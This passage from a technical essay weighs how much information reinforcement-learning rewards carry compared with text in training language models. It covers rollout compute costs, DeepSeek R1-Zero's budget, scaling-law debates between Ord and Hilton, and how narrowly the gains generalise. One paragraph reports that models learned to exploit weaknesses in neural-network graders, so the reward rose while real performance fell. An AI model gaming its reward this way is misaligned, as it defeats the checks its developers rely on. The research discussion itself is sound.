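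*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) makes a more tightly controlled comparison, with the hypotheses and the criterion for success registered before training. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 questions of mixed difficulty, each asking for the number that results from applying a chain of filters and operations to a range of whole numbers. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model attempted each question 192 times and then trained on the correct attempts. GRPO also had 192 attempts at each question, but spread them over 300 updates and sampled from the latest model each time. The untrained model scored 67.3% on the test, fine-tuning 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Fine-tuning had a 27-run search for good settings, while GRPO used one recipe unchanged.

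Each question has one right answer, so 192 verdicts can provide at most log₂ 193 = 7.6 bits about it, or about 760 bits for all 100 questions. This limit is the same for both methods, so the 9-point gap must come from how each method uses the verdicts and which attempts it collects them on.

GRPO's lead over fine-tuning comes partly from training on fresh attempts. On a subset of 73 questions that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each on attempts from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap, although this is close to the 2.3 points by which accuracy could change when Chaudhry re-evaluated a model on a different machine. The choice of attempts matters too. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts used for fine-tuning on the mixed set came from hard questions, where GRPO gained most. Chaudhry says the result doesn't contradict Xiong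 and colleagues, who resampled at every iteration.

Millidge's claim therefore holds for a model that trains on old attempts, and much more weakly for one that keeps generating new ones. It doesn't establish how many bits of text a bit of reward is worth in either case.

### Value and entropy

Decision theory has a definition of worth that doesn't depend on how reinforcement learning performs. The *value of information* is the improvement in the best decision available once the information has arrived:

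value = E[best expected payoff after the signal] − best expected payoff before it.

Suppose a model must choose between two methods, one that passes 80% of the time and one that passes 40%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Learning which is better takes 1 bit and raises the expected pass rate from 60% to 80%. If the methods instead pass 60.1% and 59.9% of the time, the same bit raises the expected pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Ten thousand bits specifying the exact wording of a forum comment don't help with this choice.

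In Chaudhry's control runs, training on rewards from a fair coin, which have the highest possible bit count, lowered the model's accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. Rewarding any attempt that finished with an explicit answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%. Training on the true verdicts, with the same questions and recipe, gave 78.7%. Each method had only one run, but the differences are large.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, connect information to reward more formally. An agent repeatedly picks an action A in an environment with an unknown feature θ, such as which method is better. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to reach it on average:

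B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ.

In the example of the two methods, an expected pass rate of 80% requires 1 bit. A rate of 70% requires picking the better method three times out of four, which requires only 1 − H(0.75) = 0.19 bits. Going from 60% to 70% therefore requires 0.19 bits and going from 70% to 80% requires another 0.81, so the value of a bit varies even within one task.

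Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent cannot reach a reward level unless it has collected at least that level's bit-equivalent, but collecting that many bits doesn't guarantee the reward. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among a finite number of options whose payoffs are random real numbers, and trying an option reveals its exact payoff. A single try yields infinite information because a real number has infinitely many digits, yet with ten options the agent never needs more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to choose the best one.

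This supports both sides of the argument over the bit count. The total is a poor guide to reward when most of the bits don't affect any decision, as critics argue, but a small total still limits reward, because reaching a given level of reward takes a minimum number of bits. The theorem covers only *bandits*, problems in which the agent's actions don't change its environment. Zhu and Van Roy leave environments that do change for later work, and they don't apply the theorem to language models.

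### The last bits of a combination

One forum commenter illustrated the mismatch between bits and capability with OpenAI's models. By the bit count, perhaps a millionth of the information in o3's weights came from reinforcement learning, but o3 seemed to improve on GPT-4o by far more than a millionth. The commenter thought this would hold even after allowing for o3's longer thinking time. To reduce the effect of thinking time, the commenter suggested comparing o3 with o1, which differ by very few bits but noticeably in ability even when both think for the same time.

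The figure of a millionth is a rough guess, but R1-Zero's gains in competition mathematics showed the same mismatch. The mismatch doesn't imply that each bit of reward is worth a million bits of text.

Suppose a thief gets one try at opening a safe whose combination is twenty binary digits. If the thief knows none of the digits, the chance of success is about one in a million, and each digit learned doubles it. The first digit raises the chance by about one in a million, while the last raises it from 50% to 100%, a gain about 500,000 times as large. Yet the digits are all alike, and if the thief had learned them in the opposite order, their values would be reversed.

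Reinforcement learning comes last in a model's training, after pretraining and mid-training have supplied most of the information the model needs. Some of the apparent value of a bit of reward must come from this timing. If reinforcement learning came first, when the model could not yet write a sentence, the same rewards would be worth almost nothing. Millidge was impressed by the gains from ten training steps, but one would expect such gains from the last small part of the information a model needs, whether or not reward is a better kind of information than text.

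Patel accepts that reward bits are valuable but replies that they arrive only within a narrow range of pass rates. He is right about tasks the model almost never passes. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, an episode provides only 0.011 bits, however valuable each bit is.

### Measuring worth without the gains

The objection as Millidge and others put it is also circular. They infer that reward bits are valuable because reinforcement learning improves models quickly, then explain the quick improvement by the value of the bits. Selecting among existing behaviours would produce the same gains, and in some models so do rewards assigned at random. The value of the bits can explain the gains only if it is estimated from something other than those gains.

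One partial estimate comes from Beirami's calculation that a worked example carries log₂(1/p) bits about how to pass its task, however long it is. At Ord's 3 bits per token, an example of 10,000 tokens contains 30,000 bits in all. Dividing 30,000 by the number of task bits gives the worth of one reward bit in bits of such text, on the assumption that all bits about the task are equally useful:

| Pass rate | Task bits in a worked example | Reward bits in an episode | Worth of a reward bit, in text bits | Break-even value |
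|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 9,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 4,500 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 3,000 | 2.6 million |

On this measure, a bit of reward is worth thousands of bits of text, as the critics claim. It reaches the break-even value at a pass rate of one half and falls further short as the task gets harder, by a factor of about 80 at a pass rate of 1%. These figures favour text in one respect, because they assume that a worked example of exactly the right task already exists. Ordinary web text contains far fewer bits about any given task, and for many tasks nobody has written examples that could be used instead of a verdict.

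A direct measurement would train two copies of the same base model for a target task chosen in advance, using the same amount of computation. One copy would learn from outside text, such as human solutions, and the other from verdicts. The experimenters would have to estimate how much of the information in each was learnable, repeat the test at several pass rates, and try both orders of training to separate a bit's quality from the effect of its position in training. They would then have to use the resulting exchange rate to predict runs that weren't used to estimate it. The studies of rejection sampling don't meet these conditions, because both sides of their comparisons learn from the model's own text.

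*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law that predicts a model's pass rate from its pretraining and the computation spent on reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher. More pretraining data also made the pass rate rise faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between that slope and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

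With such a law, one can calculate how much extra pretraining would produce the same improvement as a given amount of extra reinforcement learning. That would give an exchange rate in computation, which could be converted to bits using the number of bits each method provides per unit of computation. The rate would change with the budget. When a company divides its computation optimally, the last FLOP brings the same improvement in either method, because otherwise the company could gain by moving computation from one to the other. A bit of reward is then worth its break-even value. It is worth more if the company does less reinforcement learning than is optimal, and less if it does more.

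## Is the binding cost the computing of rollouts?

Engineers who build reinforcement-learning systems rarely talk about bits, but they do complain that generating rollouts takes up most of their GPU time. Patel's formula for bits per FLOP, from *Bits per sample*, accounts for both concerns. Rollouts that need less compute raise samples per FLOP, and more informative verdicts raise bits per sample. By this formula, halving the compute per episode raises bits per FLOP exactly as much as doubling the bits per episode.

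Real training runs are less symmetrical. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for reducing this cost, write the time a run takes roughly as

total time = N × (rollouts + scoring + update + copying the new weights to the generating machines),

where N is the number of training steps needed to reach a chosen quality. Faster generation shortens only the rollouts. If they take 70% of each step, generating them twice as fast makes the whole run 1.5 times as fast, and if they take 90%, 1.8 times. More informative episodes reduce N and therefore every term, so doubling the useful bits could make the run twice as fast.

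But the gain from faster generation is more certain, because the model learns as much from each step as before. Extra bits reduce N only if they concern the task and the update uses them. Published results seldom show which gain is larger. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 were reported to reduce both the compute needed to generate rollouts and the number of rollouts needed for learning.

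When most tasks are too hard, a trainer can get more bits per episode by choosing easier ones, without computing more rollouts. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 50% roughly doubles the entropy of a verdict. At a pass rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of 16, so a perfect filter that skipped those groups would cut the rollout work by a factor of almost seven. Once the pass rate is near one half, a pass-or-fail verdict is already close to its maximum of one bit, and using less compute per episode becomes the more promising option.

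### What one token costs

A forward pass, which runs one token through a model, takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter, takes about 4. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the token before training on it.

| FLOPs per parameter for one token | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
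|---|---|---|
| Generating the token | – | 2 |
| Forward pass in the update | 2 | 2 |
| Backward pass | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

GRPO as DeepSeek used it adds another 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, because a reference copy of the model also processes every attempt. Ord's essay for Oxford Martin AIGI counts only one forward and one backward pass per generated token, so it understates the computing that reinforcement learning needs by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, which is small next to the 30,000-fold gap.

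The difference in hardware time is much larger. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and read 3 terabytes per second from its memory, and a model has 32 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate a single token, the chip has to read all 32 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 11 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.064 milliseconds, so the chip spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

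Generating many attempts at once helps because they can share one reading of the parameters. But each attempt has its own cache of stored results for its earlier tokens, which the chip has to read again for every new token. With 64 attempts and an average cache of 1 gigabyte, the chip takes 32 milliseconds to read 96 gigabytes of caches and parameters and produce 64 tokens. The arithmetic for those tokens takes only 4 milliseconds, so generation is still about eight times slower than the arithmetic requires. During the update, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens for each reading of the parameters and is limited by the speed of its arithmetic.

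Measurements on real systems fit this picture. *SortedRL* (2026) names memory bandwidth as the main limit on rollout speed and reports that one rollout step with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1-Zero, is an exception. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that V3 has an unusually small cache that takes more arithmetic to use, so arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed when it generates long texts.

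### R1-Zero's budget

DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to compare its reinforcement learning with the pretraining of its base model. Epoch AI read an average episode length of about 4,000 tokens from a chart in an early version of DeepSeek's paper, which gives 21 billion tokens for the run's 5.3 million episodes. Epoch AI's figures for pretraining are 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours. The table uses Ord's 3 bits per token for pretraining and the maximum of 1 bit per episode for R1-Zero.

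| | Pretraining | R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 21 billion | 700 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 101,000 | 26 |
| Bits offered | 44 trillion | 5.3 million | 8 million |
| Bits per GPU-hour | 17 million | 53 | 320,000 |

The last ratio is the product of two factors. A token of pretraining text offers about 12,000 times as many bits as a token of an R1-Zero episode, and R1-Zero needed about 26 times as many GPU-hours per token. Computing rollouts therefore accounts for some of the gap, but far less than the shortage of bits does, and it makes Ord's comparison worse for reinforcement learning.

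The average length is the least certain number here. *DeepSeek-R1* gives average lengths of about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code in training examples that DeepSeek later collected from a related model. If R1-Zero's episodes had averaged 8,000 tokens, it would have needed 13 times as many GPU-hours per token as pretraining, instead of 26. Even if every attempt had reached the length limit, the run would have used 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining total.

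Extra FLOPs explain only a small part of the factor of 26. By Epoch AI's figures for the chip's speed and the FLOPs per token, pretraining used about 23% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity and R1-Zero used about 1%. Epoch AI considered even 5% unrealistically low, but it was writing before DeepSeek disclosed the batch size, and it assumed 128 times the actual number of attempts per step.

Waiting for the longest attempts probably explains much of the rest. DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 training steps, so the run had 650 rounds. The length limit was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt that reached the limit would take 11 minutes, or 22 after the limit doubled. If at least one attempt in each round reached the limit, generating these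 attempts would have taken about 143 of the run's 198 hours. The true figure may be lower, since DeepSeek had a method for speeding up generation.

The whole run was cheap nonetheless. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost about $202,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining the base model.

### Where the time goes

The share of training time that rollouts take depends mainly on how much text the model generates. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% of the average step on tasks with fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50%, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% over four algorithms. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *RollPacker* (2025), on a task where another language model grades the answers, rollouts took 71%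 of the time, grading 7% and the update 22%.

The highest figures come from *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied training runs of 32-billion-parameter models at ByteDance. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they took over 95%.

These are shares of elapsed time, and the GPUs are idle for much of it. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, an 8-billion-parameter model finished 99% of its attempts within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. He et al. found that the GPU that finished first in a step was idle for 76% of the rollout, and that existing systems left more than 46% of GPU resources idle. Eliminating 46% idle time would make training at most 1.9 times as fast.

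### What faster rollouts save

One way to reduce the idle time is *asynchronous generation*, in which some GPUs keep generating new attempts while others calculate the update. The attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model. He and colleagues describe a delay of one step as widely shown to preserve accuracy, but they warn against training on attempts that are many steps old. A policy gradient reliably raises the pass rate only if the attempts come from the current model. The training program can correct for the difference by weighting each token by

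probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it.

As the two models diverge, these weights vary more and add noise. Some asynchronous systems discard attempts that are too old, which wastes the computation that produced them.

*Speculative decoding* speeds up generation. A faster method guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Checking several tokens takes about as much reading from memory as generating one, so the accepted tokens add little time. The checking rule leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, unlike other shortcuts. For example, *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that generating at lower numerical precision introduces a mismatch between the model that writes the attempts and the model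 in training.

He et al. take the guesses from the model's earlier attempts at the same question, where they found 75% to 95% of the tokens reusable. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. A similar method in *Beat the long tail* (2025) cut rollout time by more than 30% with the same reward curve. For large training runs, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports rollouts about twice as fast and training overall 1.7 times as fast, which implies that rollouts had taken about 80% of training time. The gains are smaller when a separate model makes the guesses, because that model also needs computing time. According to *BubbleSpec* (2026), this overhead reduces the gains at the large batch sizes typical of rollouts.

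Shorter episodes save computation in proportion to the tokens they remove, but they can also remove what the model needs to solve hard problems. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both the length of R1-Zero's answers and its performance jumped. Some systems pause a very long attempt and let the model finish it in a later step. Much of such an attempt then comes from outdated weights, as He and colleagues point out. *BatchGen* (2026) speeds up the last few long attempts in each batch without pausing them, which saves 5% to 10% of rollout time.

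Patel suggests estimating the final score early in an episode, so the model need not finish every attempt. DeepSeek doubts that this works well for long reasoning, because the model may revise or contradict its earlier steps.

The reported savings speed up training by anywhere from a few percent to a factor of 2.6. That matters a great deal to a company paying for the GPUs, but even several such gains combined would leave most of the 320,000-fold difference in bits per GPU-hour.

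### Noise ties the two costs together

Each training step needs many rollouts because a single rollout gives a very noisy estimate of how the model should change. *Gradient variance* measures this noise, and averaging over n independent rollouts divides it by n. Noisier estimates therefore require more rollouts.

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, worked out how the noise depends on the length of an episode. Let R be the score, T the number of tokens and Sₜ the gradient of the log-probability of token t. The update from one episode is R × (S₁ + … + S_T), and its variance is

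Σₜ Var(R Sₜ) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(R Sᵢ, R Sⱼ).

The formula has T variance terms but T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms, or about 50 million for an episode of 10,000 tokens. In the worst case Jang describes, all the covariances are positive and of similar size, and the variance grows with the square of the length. He earlier said in a podcast that treating each token as a separate action makes training noisier than treating the whole answer as one action. He withdraws this in the erratum because, with a single score at the end, every token gets the same R either way, so the two updates are identical.

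For a pass-or-fail score, the worst-case variance grows more slowly than the number of pairs suggests. When the model trains on its own fresh attempts, each Sₜ averages zero whatever came before it, so any two of them have zero covariance before the score is applied. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their T separate variances, and multiplying the sum by a score of 0 or 1 cannot increase that variance. If the tokens contribute about equally, the variance grows at most in proportion to the length. Growth with the square of the length requires scores that grow with the length, such as a total of rewards from many steps.

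Computation can still grow with the square of the episode length. If doubling the length doubles the variance of the update but leaves its useful part the same size, the trainer needs twice as many episodes, each twice as long. In the earlier example of 101 independent choices, detecting the effect of one choice took about 630 attempts. With 401 choices, each changes the pass rate by about 4 percentage points instead of 8, and detecting it takes about 2,500 attempts, so the model makes about 16 times as many choices in total. Real text probably requires less computation, because many tokens are nearly certain and their gradients are close to zero.

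The pass rate also affects how many episodes the trainer needs. Suppose a choice shifts the log-odds of passing by a small amount δ. It then changes the pass rate by about p(1 − p)δ, while the variance of the verdict is p(1 − p), so the number of episodes needed to detect the effect is proportional to

1 / (p(1 − p)δ²).

At a pass rate of 10%, this is 2.8 times as many episodes as at 50%, and at 1% it is 25 times as many. Counting bits gives similar multiples, 2.1 at 10% and 12 at 1%. A shortage of bits and a shortage of computation are therefore largely the same problem, because the GPUs have to generate more rollouts when each verdict is less informative.

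### When tasks or graders run out

Reducing the compute needed for rollouts helps only if the model has suitable tasks to attempt. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, so it probably had plenty of them. He and colleagues describe training runs that go through the same questions 50 to 100 times. Their own systems usually make 16 attempts at each question per pass, which would add up to 800 to 1,600 attempts per question. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the right-or-wrong verdicts on those attempts can provide at most 10 bits in total, however little compute each attempt takes, so a long run can use up its questions.

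The large share of reusable tokens may be a sign that the questions are used up. It makes speculative decoding work well, but it also suggests that the GPUs spend much of their time generating text similar to what they generated before. The overlap doesn't prove that the questions are used up, because similar attempts can still end in different verdicts. If they are, new questions would help more than faster generation.

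DeepSeek's results in software engineering suggest a shortage of tasks. Its finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, up from 39.2% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3 chat model, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek writes that it had very little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering and expects the next version to improve. It had about 8,000 bug-fixing problems, compared with 26,000 mathematics questions.

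In other fields, the constraint is a lack of reliable graders. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It also avoided neural networks as graders for reasoning tasks, because models learned to exploit the graders' weaknesses. Random grading errors average out over enough rollouts, so cheaper computation can make up for them, but further training teaches the model to exploit systematic errors. When DeepSeek used a neural network to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. In the final stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

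## Does a low bit count predict how reinforcement learning scales and generalises?

A company that has enough tasks and reliable graders still needs to know what it would gain from ten times more reinforcement learning. Ord has used the bit count to explain two pessimistic answers, that the gains grow slowly with computation and that they stay close to the skills the company trains.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

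When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME problems. One plots accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation used for *inference*, the work a model does when it answers a question. Both computation axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of 100. Ord measured the slopes and checked them against a chart from the launch of o3 that covers a factor of 10,000 in reinforcement learning computation.

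| What grew | Growth in computation | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (o1) | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning (o1, then o3) | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gains about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference.

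Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. He cites estimates by Jones (2021) and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT step would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. In general, matching an x-fold increase in pretraining would take an x³-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord remarks that such poor scaling "fits with" the low bit count.

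The slope matters more now because reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training computation. Increasing it tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation, added only about 9% to the total. In July 2025, an xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

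### Why a constant handicap does not flatten the curve

Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, replied to Ord that a low bit count cannot by itself produce a shallower slope. Suppose a model's score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in computation C, and suppose reinforcement learning gets only a ten-thousandth as much out of each FLOP. Then

score = a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀ C.

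On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts right by four orders of magnitude, but each further tenfold increase still adds b points. The slope falls only if information per FLOP shrinks faster as training goes on than it does in pretraining.

Ord agreed that the theory did not have quite the right form to explain the measured slope, but he still thought it might explain part of it. He said he had meant to draw a qualitative connection between two inefficiencies that both looked very large.

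Hilton suggested three reasons why information per FLOP might fall during reinforcement learning:

- **Rising accuracy.** Verdicts carry less information as the pass rate nears 100%, but so does text as the model's predictions improve. Better-chosen training material can help in both cases, so it is unclear which method suffers more.
- **Longer episodes.** Harder tasks need longer reasoning, which lowers the bits per token. Pretraining has no equivalent, so Hilton counted this one clearly against reinforcement learning.
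- **Overfitting.** If the training tasks differ from the benchmark, less and less of what the model learns from them is relevant to the benchmark.

### How growing episodes flatten it

Ord took up the second reason, and he and Hilton worked out its size between them. Let the n-th episode of a run have a length proportional to nᵏ. The computation for N episodes is then proportional to

C ∝ 1ᵏ + 2ᵏ + … + Nᵏ ≈ N^(k+1)/(k+1),

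so that

log N = (log C)/(k+1) + a constant.

If the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in the number of episodes, it rises by b/(k+1) points for each tenfold increase in computation. When episode length is constant, k is 0 and the slope doesn't change. When episode length grows linearly with the number of episodes, k is 1 and the slope halves, because 100 times more computation produces only 10 times more episodes.

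Linear growth in episode length would therefore explain a factor of 2. Ord's factor of 3 is a factor of 2 for reinforcement learning relative to inference, multiplied by a factor of 1.5 for inference relative to pretraining. To explain the full factor of 3, episode length would have to grow with the square of the number of episodes.

The calculation assumes that progress depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes, with the same b that pretraining has for tokens. Nobody has shown that, and Ord called his assumptions fairly big. The calculation also counts longer episodes only as extra compute, although Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. A model that learns to think for longer uses more compute per episode but also scores higher, so growing length has opposing effects on the slope.

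### The lengths in R1-Zero's run

Ord took his evidence for linear growth from DeepSeek's chart of R1-Zero's average answer length, but he mistook training steps for episodes. He read the chart as a rise from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 episodes, or about one token per episode. According to the caption in *DeepSeek-R1*, the axis counts training steps of 512 episodes each, so the rise took about 4.1 million episodes and the average answer grew by one token about every 480 episodes.

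This mistake doesn't affect the exponent. Every step has the same number of episodes, so growth that is linear in steps is also linear in episodes, and k is still 1.

The starting length does matter a little, because the answers did not start from zero. For any pattern of growth, the slope falls by the ratio

current length / average length so far.

When length grows as nᵏ, this ratio is k + 1. By Ord's figures, R1-Zero's ratio is 1 at the start, 1.5 after 1,000 steps and 1.9 after 8,000. So his factor of 2 is about right for the later part of the run.

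One run cannot show that the pattern continues. Episodes would have to become about 100 times longer to halve the slope across the whole 10,000-fold range of OpenAI's chart, and at some point they reach the length limit that engineers set. Hilton pointed out that a company can avoid the loss by controlling episode length, though it has less reason to do so while good tasks are scarcer than computation.

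Hilton guessed that reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, and by less if episode length is fixed. By his figures, matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. By Ord's, it would take a million times more. Hilton expected part of the gap to close because better data can reduce overfitting. Reinforcement learning started with so little computation that adding more was at first much cheaper than writing new tasks. Once computation becomes the larger expense, companies should spend more on tasks, and reinforcement learning should then scale more like pretraining.

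### What later scaling studies found

The evidence for any of these exponents is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Ord read slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the axis, and it advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The missing numbers are the lesser problem, since Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative values that confirm the factor of 100. It matters more that a better training recipe can change the slope. Epoch AI points to public experiments in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small share of the training cost.

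The experiments are those of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They describe the pass rate on held-out questions with an S-shaped curve,

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. For their own recipe, ScaleRL, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

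Hilton's argument can be restated in this formula. A constant 10,000-fold handicap multiplies C_mid by 10,000 and leaves B unchanged. If the pass rate follows such a curve in the number of episodes, growing episode length divides B by k + 1. Neither effect changes the ceiling, A.

The ceiling changed in the experiments, sometimes without any extra feedback. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, well outside the 2-point margin of error. In the finished recipe, this choice mattered little for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger Llama-4 Scout. Scout overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

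Another test varied the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of attempts in a batch the same. By the group bound for questions with one right answer, a batch of 768 attempts could yield at most 304 bits with 8 attempts per question and 121 with 32. The fitted curves were nearly the same, so the 2.5-fold difference in the bound had no visible effect on learning, though the actual yields may have been closer together.

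Other results are consistent with the bit count. Dropping questions that the model already passed at least 90% of the time, where a verdict carries less than half a bit, raised the ceiling. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress and lowered B, as expected if each verdict used more tokens. But it also raised the ceiling, so runs with the longer limit eventually did better.

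Khatri and colleagues also saw something like the overfitting Hilton describes. With small batches, the model stopped improving on outside benchmarks while it was still improving on held-out questions from the training set. Larger batches of the same kind of question prevented this, so new data may not be the only remedy.

Companies have since reported steady gains at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the pass rate on training tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, along with smooth gains on held-out tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the same pattern over thousands of steps. Both measure training in steps, but the Ord–Hilton derivation is about computation. If episodes lengthened in proportion to the number of steps, a straight line against the logarithm of steps would also be straight against the logarithm of computation,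 but half as steep. But episode length does not have to grow as a fixed power of the number of episodes. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on AIME problems its model first improved by thinking for longer, then shortened its reasoning sharply, then lengthened it again as its scores rose further.

A straight-line fit over part of the range is also weak evidence about the rest. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two reinforcement learning runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. Up to step 200, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, using nearly twice the computation, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Ord's million-fold figure extends a straight line well beyond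 the 10,000-fold range of his data, although he describes that line as presumably the middle of an S-curve.

Scaling results also depend on the choice of score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents to play two video games and predicted results across a 100-fold range of computation. Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than average points per episode. Ord measured his slopes in percentage points on one mathematics competition, and a different score could give different ratios.

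### Are the gains narrow?

In his earlier essay for Oxford Martin AIGI, Ord also suggests that low information efficiency will leave a model with fewer gains outside the skills it trains on, though it will not limit how good the model becomes at those skills. His precedents are DeepMind's game-playing programs. The company hoped that its Atari system would carry lessons from one game to another, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. GPT-3 and GPT-4, by contrast, had abilities that their makers had not known about. Ord expects far fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, so progress on a targeted benchmark will be a weaker sign of a model's general ability.

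R1-Zero looks like a good example. DeepSeek trained it only on tasks with checkable answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports how it compares with the finished R1, which had further training of several kinds:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 12.2 | 53.3 |

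But the number of bits does not explain this pattern well, and the choice of tasks seems to matter more. R1's last stage of training was also reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek added general requests and rewards for helpfulness only in its final 400 steps. During that stage the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The score depends on a language model's judgement, so the gain may be partly a matter of style. Helpfulness rewards are also graded and can carry more than one bit. Still, a few hundred steps with the right tasks improved a skill that 10,400 steps of other tasks had left weak.

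Cheng and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they also trained models with a method that supplies many more bits. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, and also trained both by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The reinforcement learning run made 16 attempts at each of 512 questions in each of 200 steps, so its verdicts carried at most about 420,000 bits. If the solutions averaged 1,000 tokens at 1 bit per token, they contained 40 million bits, about 100 times as many.

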